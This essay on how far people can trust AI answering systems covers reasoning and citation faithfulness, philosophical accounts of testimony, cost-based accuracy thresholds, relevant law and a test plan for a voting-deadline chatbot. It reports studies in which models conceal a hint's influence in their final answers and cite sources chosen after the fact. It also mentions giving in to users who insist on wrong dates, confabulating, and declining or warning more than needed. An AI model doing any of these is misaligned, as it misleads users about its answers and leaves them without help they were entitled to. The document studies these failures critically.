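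Hila's worry about society doesn't depend on this question. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and engineers use equations without proving them. This works because at each stage some specialist has understood the reasons. If the specialists also defer to AI systems, there may be many reliable results that nobody understands, and fewer people who could notice an error.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

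Many answering systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and many cite pages. These printed reasons count as the system's own only if they helped to produce the answer. Ingrid, for example, had good evidence about a neighborhood, but it was not the reason for her judgment, because she ignored it and judged the neighborhood by a black cat.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) puts this in terms of two routes. Written reasoning is faithful if the question affects the answer through the reasoning:

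question → written reasoning → answer.

It is unfaithful if the model takes a shortcut straight from the question to the answer, however sensible the text in between may look.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as an answer the user seemed to favor. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers, which are all that many users see.

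Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence but suppress it in their answers. Part of the gap may arise simply because a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. The percentages are also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but also that models can keep writing long after they have reached one. A tester can check whether the answer depends on the reasoning by inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes, the method used in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The answer to a long dosage calculation probably depends on the written steps, but a model asked about warfarin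 and ibuprofen may reach its answer at once and then write an explanation that has no effect on it.

A citation can also be correct without showing where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between a model that cites a document it used to produce its answer and a model that already had the answer and then found a document that agreed with it.

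Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by copying four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

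Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three versions trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. But they measured how often a few matching words can attract a citation when planted in a passage, and ordinary pages don't contain planted words.

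Reasons that did not produce an answer can still become the user's reasons for believing it. A valid proof is valid however its author found it, and a drug regulator's warning supports the answer even if the model looked for it afterwards. But a page chosen because it agrees is weaker evidence. Suppose an answer is 90 percent likely to be right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the user opens the cited page and finds that it supports the answer. If the system searched first, it might find such a page for 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The odds then rise to

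9 × 0.95 / 0.20 = 42.75,

or about 98 percent. If the system answered first and then looked for a page that agreed, it might find one for 60 percent of wrong answers. The odds would then rise only to 9 × 0.95 / 0.60 = 14.25, or about 93 percent.

### Learning from a teacher or an instrument

Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher, Stella, whose faith keeps her from believing in evolution. Stella recognizes that the scientific evidence supports it and that her job is to teach it, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. According to Lackey, the pupils come to know this because Stella's statement is reliable, even though Stella doesn't know it herself, since she doesn't believe it.

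If Lackey is right, a system's lack of beliefs doesn't by itself prevent people from learning from it. But the example doesn't show that the source doesn't need reasons. Stella understands the evidence, even though it doesn't persuade her, and she could explain it to a pupil who asked. She also works for a school that can check what she teaches.

Sosa's account of instruments requires less of the source and more of the user. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) explains that, for Sosa, people can trust their senses without first having evidence that those senses are reliable, but they need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. That basis gets stronger as the instrument keeps giving correct results. Sosa extends this to testimony because he regards language as an instrument that gives us access to other people's minds. On this account, a thermometer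 can give knowledge to someone with good grounds for trusting it, and Truetemp's problem is that he has no such grounds for trusting his device.

Freiman objects that Sosa doesn't explain how users get their evidence of reliability, and that theories of instruments deal with readings rather than claims in ordinary language. Theories of testimony do deal with such claims but assume a human speaker who can be morally responsible for them. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs". This category describes chatbots better but doesn't settle when to trust them.

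Evidence of reliability is harder to collect for an answering system than for an instrument that measures one thing. A driver with a faulty fuel gauge soon finds out by running out of fuel, but a patient who gets bad advice about two drugs may never find out. Fifty good recipes from a system are also little evidence that it knows about warfarin. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that fluent conversation can encourage more trust than a system deserves, and that users cannot easily correct this because they cannot see how the system works.

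### Why the usual checks fail

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers five ways people decide whether to believe what they read and argues that none of them works well with chatbots.

| Check | Why it works with people | Magnus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An established source has earned its reputation | A chatbot has no concern for the truth, so it can't be an authority |
| Expert style | People who write like physicists usually know some physics | A language model can produce the style without the knowledge |
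| Plausibility | An absurd claim is probably false, and a plausible one that someone sincerely asserts may be true | An absurd answer is still a warning, but a plausible one may be a guess |
| Testing on familiar facts | A source's knowledge rarely runs out exactly where the reader's does | Good answers on one topic say little about the next |
| Comparing sources | Separate sources seldom make the same mistake | Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little |

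Magnus found an example of the problem with familiar facts by asking ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a name that appears in only a handful of papers. Asked directly, ChatGPT said it had no information. But when Magnus first asked about a well-known related argument, which it could explain quite well, it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. A reader who had tested it on the familiar argument would have trusted what it wrote about the thesis.

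That was ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. Newer systems can look things up and give a confidence figure, so a plausible answer is no longer always a guess with no sign of its uncertainty. The objections about familiar facts and comparing sources have held up better, since models can fail close variants of questions they get right, and different models often make the same errors, as Kelly and colleagues found.

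Magnus also doubts that an error rate for chatbots makes sense, because it would depend on the chatbot, the date, the topic and the wording. An assessor can deal with this by testing each kind of question and each new version separately, but a user can't do that from a chat window.

### Schneider's four requirements

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, argues that chatbots give their users neither kind of justification. Schneider bases the case against their reliability on hallucinations, sycophancy, biased content and erratic behavior in the models of the time. Hila, writing the same year, thought chatbots were increasingly reliable. Neither gives an error rate for a particular use. Both could be partly right, since a system may be reliable about capital cities but unreliable about rare drugs.

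For internalist justification, Schneider requires that users, or experts they have good reason to trust, can tell:

- how the system generated the output;
- where its "reasons" came from, including the quality of the data;
- that nobody has tampered with the system;
- where something went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

An explanation of how an answer was produced is a lot to ask for. Few people could explain how a digital thermometer produces its reading, and no doctor can say how her brain produced a diagnosis, although she can give reasons for it. An internalist could settle for good evidence that the source is reliable. Still, a hospital that relies on an AI system should be able to rule out tampering and trace errors.

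Schneider's argument about updates is harder to answer. An update can make both an error rate and users' reasons for trusting the system out of date, and users may not notice the change. A hospital could keep using one version or test each new one before switching.

### Are chatbots indifferent to the truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech without concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which is meant to hide the truth. Magnus applies the term to everything a chatbot writes. He argues that telling a chatbot to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt, because it has a model of what people write but no model of the world. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, agrees that language models only predict likely words and contain nothing that could care about the right answer.

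The Othello experiment seems to count against this, because that model did represent the board. Magnus replies that its training data contained only games. A chatbot also learns from histories of Othello and essays about Shakespeare's play, so any board it represents is only a small part of its model of what people write, and the rest may interfere. This would explain why a chatbot sometimes makes illegal moves, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no model of the world. Llama 2 also learned from text on all sorts of subjects, yet its internal map of places is fairly accurate.

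A source can also be accurate without caring about the truth. A thermometer is accurate because its reading depends on the temperature. Frankfurt's bullshitter is a bad source because he would say the same thing whatever the facts were. The overcautious system's warnings are like this, but many answers from other systems change with the evidence.

Landes's account also leaves out the later stages of training. Rewards for correct answers make what a model writes depend on the truth, while rewards for pleasing people or for lucky guesses can have the opposite effect. The charge of indifference to truth may therefore be fair for only some of a system's answers.

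Even if the charge is fair, people can learn from bullshit when they can check it themselves. Landes imagines bluffing about a village in the background of a Monet painting. A friend studies the painting, sees that the remark is right, and still knows this after Landes admits to bluffing. The friend couldn't check a bluff about how long someone slept last night in the same way. Computer code is more like the painting, since a user can check it by running it.

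### What a user must be able to check

People can gain knowledge from a system that has none, as they do from thermometers. But a user who knows nothing about the system's reliability is in much the same position as Truetemp. Suppose a patient picks the first medical app in a list, and it happens to be excellent. It correctly answers that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, and the patient believes it. Some externalists would say that the patient knows this. But the patient would have trusted a bad app just as readily, so if the patient's method is "asking the first app in the list", the belief could easily have been false.

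To avoid depending on such luck, the patient needs either good grounds for trusting the system on this kind of question or a way to check the answer. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) compares choosing between AI systems with choosing between human experts. Patients can rarely judge a doctor's reasoning, but they can find out whether the doctor has a license, which depends on exams that other people set and grade. The equivalent for an answering system would be an independent tester's published results for the current version on questions about drug interactions.

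Approval from a second AI model is weaker evidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* separates tools that observe the world, such as sensors and database queries, from tools that generate claims, such as another language model labeled "risk expert". It argues that software should never treat generated claims as observations. That is sensible, but the paper goes too far when it proposes that generated claims always count as weak support. If tests show that the second model catches most of the first one's errors, its approval is useful evidence, even though it has observed nothing.

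The patient can check the answer itself by opening the cited page and seeing whether it supports the claim, who published it and when. If the page is the official leaflet for warfarin, the patient can know about the interaction from the leaflet, and the system's error rate matters much less, though the system still helped by finding the page. For a rare drug with no leaflet online and no published test results, the patient can check neither the system nor the answer, and should ask a pharmacist before taking anything.

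## Setting the reliability required for a given use

If a system declines to answer a question about a rare drug, the patient loses some time asking a pharmacist, but a patient who acts on a wrong answer may end up in hospital. Comparing consequences like these is one way to decide how likely it should be that an answer is right before a system gives it.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer is worth G to the user, a wrong one costs L, and no answer leaves the user no better or worse off. If an answer has probability p of being right, the system should give it when

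pG − (1 − p)L > 0,

which simplifies to

p > L/(L + G).

Only the ratio of L to G matters. The scoring penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer is this ratio when G is 1 point.

| Use | What a wrong answer may do | L to G | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Lose a point in a quiz | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Voting deadline | Make someone miss the deadline | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Drug dose | Injure a patient | 999 to 1 | 0.999 |

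The ratios are illustrative, and someone has to choose them. The choice matters most when the stakes are high. If a wrong dose were 99 times as bad as a right one is good, instead of 999 times, the threshold would be 0.99, which allows ten times as many errors.

The threshold applies to each answer, so a system can meet it on average and still give answers that it should have withheld. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions about voting deadlines, with a 99 percent chance of being right on 900 of them and a 60 percent chance on the other 100. Its expected accuracy is 95.1 percent, just above the 95 percent threshold for G = 1 and L = 19. But each of the 900 answers is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.8 on average, and each of the 100 is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 19 = −7. The 100 doubtful answers therefore lose 700 of the 720 points that the others gain.

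L is an average over different mistakes. A voter who hears a date that is too early may only have to hurry, a harm of 1. If the date is too late, the voter may miss the chance to vote, a harm of 91. If four in five wrong dates are too early, the average harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 91 = 19. If all of them are too late, the average is 91 and the threshold rises to about 0.99. A tester should therefore count dates that are too late separately.

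### What the user would do without the answer

When a system declines to answer, the user usually does something else. If V is the average value of what the user would do instead, the system should answer when pG − (1 − p)L > V, or

p > (L + V)/(L + G).

The table shows how the threshold changes in four situations. Where the left column has three figures, they are for trivia, voting and doses, in that order.

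| Situation | Trivia | Voting deadline | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining costs nothing and nobody checks | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| The user catches 90 percent of wrong answers | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.990 |
| Referral costs the user 0.5, 5 or 100 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.899 |
| The user would ask a person who is right 80, 98 or 99.5 percent of the time | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| The user would guess, and be right 25, 60 or 90 percent of the time | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

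If users catch a share k of the wrong answers before acting on them, the expected loss from a wrong answer falls from L to (1 − k)L. This leaves out the time checking takes and assumes users keep checking. A pharmacist who rarely finds a mistake may pay less attention. If the share of wrong doses caught fell from 90 to 50 percent, the threshold would rise from 0.990 to 0.998. A developer also can't assume ordinary users will catch errors, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them.

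If referring the user elsewhere does them harm R, then V = −R. For example, a patient who has to wait until morning for a pharmacist may miss an important dose. The harm from the delay can lower the threshold well below 0.999, and if the delay is as harmful as a wrong dose, the system should give its best answer no matter how unsure it is. High stakes therefore raise the threshold only when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

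When the user would otherwise ask a person who is right with probability h, the formula reduces to p > h, so the system should answer if it is more likely to be right than that person. This raises the threshold for voting from 0.95 to 0.98, because asking an election clerk who is right 98 percent of the time is better than getting no answer. It lowers the threshold for doses from 0.999 to 0.995, but only if a nurse who is right 99.5 percent of the time would choose a dose if the system didn't. If the patient can safely wait, neither the nurse nor a system that is 99.7 percent likely to be right should choose the dose.

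The same formula applies to a user who would otherwise guess. Someone who remembers their dose correctly nine times out of ten, and will take a dose with or without an answer, is better off with any answer that is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

### Asserting only what one knows

Philosophers have proposed standards that don't start from the consequences of error. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know, a rule called the knowledge norm of assertion. It would explain why "The bank is open, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that some philosophers also treat knowledge as the standard for belief and action.

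The norm is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes rival views on which assertion requires knowledge in some situations and only justified belief in others. Kvanvig points out in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides accept exceptions, such as when someone's life is at stake. If a patient has swallowed an unfamiliar pill and a system estimates a 70 percent chance that it is poisonous, telling the patient to treat it as poison is better than saying nothing.

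The norm may forbid too much if it is applied literally to answering systems. If the systems have no beliefs, then on most definitions they know nothing, and the norm would forbid them to assert anything, even what is true and useful. Stella, the creationist teacher, breaks the norm whenever she teaches evolution, because she does not believe it. One could relax the norm by dropping the belief requirement and requiring only that an answer be safe or track the truth.

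Even then, the norm helps more with how to word an answer than with whether to give one. In a quiz, a system that is 60 percent sure of a date shouldn't state it flatly, but it can say "probably 1603". For a voting deadline, a system that has just read the election office's current page can state the date without hedging. The norm can't be used to set an acceptable number of wrong doses, because any false answer breaks it, however good the evidence was.

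### Letting the standard rise with the stakes

Keith DeRose's bank cases, which Jason Stanley later adapted, suggest that how much evidence people need depends on how serious a mistake would be. On a Friday, Hannah plans to deposit a check but considers waiting until Saturday. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If it hardly matters when the money arrives, many people would say she knows the bank will be open. If missing a Monday deadline would be disastrous, they are less willing to say so, although her evidence is the same.

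Stanley concludes that knowledge itself depends partly on the stakes, a view called pragmatic encroachment. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines an alternative, that Hannah knows in both cases but the high stakes stop her from using what she knows as a reason to wait. Richard Rudner made a related point about science in 1953, arguing that deciding whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it involves an ethical judgment.

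A person setting a requirement doesn't need to settle whether the stakes affect knowledge or only action, because Hannah should check the opening hours either way. The formula L/(L + G) gives the required reliability as a number. Its results are sensible for all three uses, though partly because the ratios were chosen to fit them.

A system often can't tell what is at stake in a question. "When does voter registration close in Ohio?" could come from a voter or from a student writing an essay. The operator of a service for voters can assume that the person asking is a voter. A general chatbot could ask, or it could require the reliability a voter needs for everyone, which would leave a few of the student's questions unanswered.

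### Matching the best human source

Another standard is that a system should be at least as reliable as the best human source available to the user. One advantage is that people already accept the human error rate. This standard also fits the formula for a user who would otherwise ask someone else, in which the system should answer if p > h.

Requiring a system to match the best available source is too strict for trivia if that source is a quiz champion, because a wrong guess harms nobody. The standard works well for voting deadlines, because the election office sets or publishes the date. A system should match the office's page or send the voter there. The standard may be too lenient for drug doses. If the best pharmacist were right 98 percent of the time, matching that rate would allow 20 times as many errors as requiring 99.9 percent accuracy.

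Two sources with the same error rate can also do different amounts of harm. A clerk who misremembers a deadline misleads the people who call that day. A system that has learned the wrong deadline may give it to everyone who asks until someone corrects it. A comparison between AI systems and people should therefore include how many people a mistake reaches and how long it goes uncorrected.

### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

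*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. The paper distinguishes truthfulness, saying only what is true, from honesty, saying only what one believes. It prefers to require truthfulness because testers can check it without finding out what the system believes. Rewarding honesty alone could also backfire, since a system that gains from saying something false would have an incentive to believe it.

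Evaluators estimate how likely a statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, and consider how other AI systems built for similar purposes would answer in the same position. In one example, a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. The claim is negligent if almost all comparable systems would describe the hat more accurately or say that they don't know. Because the comparison is with other systems, a company can't excuse a false answer by choosing a weak model. The standard also rises as those systems improve.

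Evans and colleagues would set different thresholds for different fields and allow a system to decline to answer. They would also let it express unpopular views if it made clear that it was unsure and that most experts disagreed. They worry that whoever judges truthfulness could come under political control, so they aim to prevent only flagrant falsehoods at first.

Averages can hide those. If evaluators give each claim an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the paper suggests measuring how bad a claim is as

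(1 − accuracy)ᵃ,

where a larger a puts more weight on serious falsehoods. With a = 1, ten claims that each score 0.9 are together as bad as one that scores 0. With a = 2, the ten add up to only 0.1, and the single falsehood still counts as 1.

The proposal also relies on users asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of research would change their minds. These questions are good for exposing misleading answers but less reliable for finding honest mistakes, because models often repeat the same error when asked again.

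The standard works well for voting deadlines, because a system that gives last year's date when the new one is on the official page has made an avoidable mistake. It works less well for drug doses, because it permits errors that no current system could have recognized, even when they harm patients.

| Standard | Trivia | Voting deadline | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert only what one knows | Allows "probably", but not a flat guess | Allows a flat answer after checking the official page | Gives no acceptable error rate |
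| Raise the standard with the stakes | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Match the best human source | Stricter than necessary | Works well, because the official page is available | Too lenient if the best person makes too many errors |
| Avoid negligent falsehoods | Excuses wrong answers to hard questions | Rules out last year's date | Excuses errors beyond current AI |

Requiring more reliability when the stakes are higher is the best starting point, because it is the only one of the four approaches that gives a number for each use. The calculation then includes the human source the user would otherwise consult. The negligence standard is more useful after an error, for deciding whether the developer is to blame.

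### What the law requires

The accuracy rule in the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, but neither page gives a number.

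The rule does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a starting date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses in employment and criminal justice. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need in order to comply. High-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

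Data protection law already requires accuracy, but only for information about people. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate. It asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that Ireland's data protection authority was handling the complaint in October 2026, and that whether an invented claim counts as personal data depends on if it appears factual or fictional.

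GDPR enforcement has had little success so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Even strict enforcement would not help someone who got a wrong dose or deadline, since neither is information about a person.

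Ordinary negligence law covers more kinds of answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a man who booked flights after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's web page, which the chatbot linked to, said that customers could not claim the reduced fare after travelling.

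To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

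The tribunal in that case required reasonable care rather than a specific error rate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have been enough. It also comes from a small-claims tribunal, and courts elsewhere may decide differently. Still, it suggests that companies take a risk if they set a lower threshold on the assumption that customers will check the answers.

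Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, found no such general duty in EU law and argued for creating one. Their main concern is "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. Each answer may do too little harm for anyone to sue, but together they could damage science, education and public debate. The EU's product liability rules, then still in draft, mainly covered death, injury, property damage and loss of data.

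Wachter and colleagues also doubted that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, would apply to ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot on the list of services that face the Act's stricter rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). But the researchers' second objection still holds, because the Act doesn't require platforms to monitor and correct inaccurate outputs.

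The closest precedent found is a German case from 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology". The suggestions came from other users' searches, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they infringed his rights because people expect suggestions to have some connection with the name. Google did not have to filter suggestions in advance, but once it learned of a violation it had to prevent similar ones. The case concerned damage to a reputation, so the ruling may not extend to ordinary mistakes.

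The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would require developers to align their models with reliable sources, draw on a range of views, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public. This would suit contested questions, such as the effects of a minimum wage. It would help less with questions about drug doses, where a wider range of sources may just add outdated ones. Like the existing rules, it sets no acceptable error rate, so whoever deploys a system has to choose one.

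### A specification for voting deadlines

Suppose a nonprofit wants to run an AI system that tells American voters, in English and Spanish, when they must register, request a mail ballot and return it. The figures below are illustrative, but each follows from a stated assumption.

As before, a wrong date costs 19 times as much as a right one gains. A voter whom the system sends to the election office's website will find the right date 98 percent of the time, and the effort of looking costs a fifth of what a right answer is worth. The threshold is then

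0.98 − 0.2/(19 + 1) = 0.97,

so no more than 3 percent of answers should be wrong. The nonprofit divides this between three causes:

- **Changed deadlines:** one deadline in ten has changed since the last election. If the system misses 10 percent of the changes, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of its answers will be wrong.
- **Insistent users:** one user in five insists on a wrong date. If the system gives in to 5 percent of them, another 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 percent will be wrong.
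- **Everything else:** this leaves 1 percent for all other errors.

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class error rate | Below 3 percent in each of six classes (three deadlines in two languages) | Grade 400 answers per class against official sources; no more than six may be wrong |
| Update rate | Gives the new date at least 90 percent of the time | Change the date in a copy of the official page and ask again |
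| Resistance rate | Keeps the right date at least 95 percent of the time | Leave the page alone and have the user insist on a wrong date |
| Calibration | Average confidence no more than 1 point above accuracy overall, or 2 points in any class | Compare the two across all 2,400 answers |
| Abstention | Answers only at 97 percent confidence or more; declines at most 5 percent of questions that the official page settles and at least 95 percent of those it leaves open | Ask both kinds of question in both languages |
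| Retesting | Passes every test again after any change to the model, its instructions or its search tool | Use new questions, and keep the old version running until the new one passes |

In the error test, one conversation in five should include an insistent user, so that the result reflects real use. A system with a 3 percent error rate in a class would have only about a 4 percent chance of passing in that class. A system with a 1 percent error rate would pass in all six classes only about half the time, so the developer should aim for about 0.5 percent. These figures assume independent errors. If the system tends to get every question about a particular state wrong, 400 answers will provide less information than 400 independent ones.

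The update and resistance rates come from a paired test, and they are hard for a small model to meet. Even with the best method that He and colleagues tried, Qwen3.5-9B would miss the required update rate by 30 points and the required resistance rate by one point.

The abstention limits apply in each language because the chatbots in the October election test failed to answer voting questions more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. When the system declines a question, it should link to the right election office, since the threshold is based on voters being able to find that office easily. The tester should then make the system answer the questions it declined. If at least 97 percent of those answers are right, the system declines too often.

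Repeated testing raises the chance that an unreliable version passes by luck. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions that are each wrong 3 percent of the time in one class and nearly perfect in the others. Each has about a 4 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 59 percent. The nonprofit should therefore record every failed attempt and ask for a larger test when a version passes after several failures.
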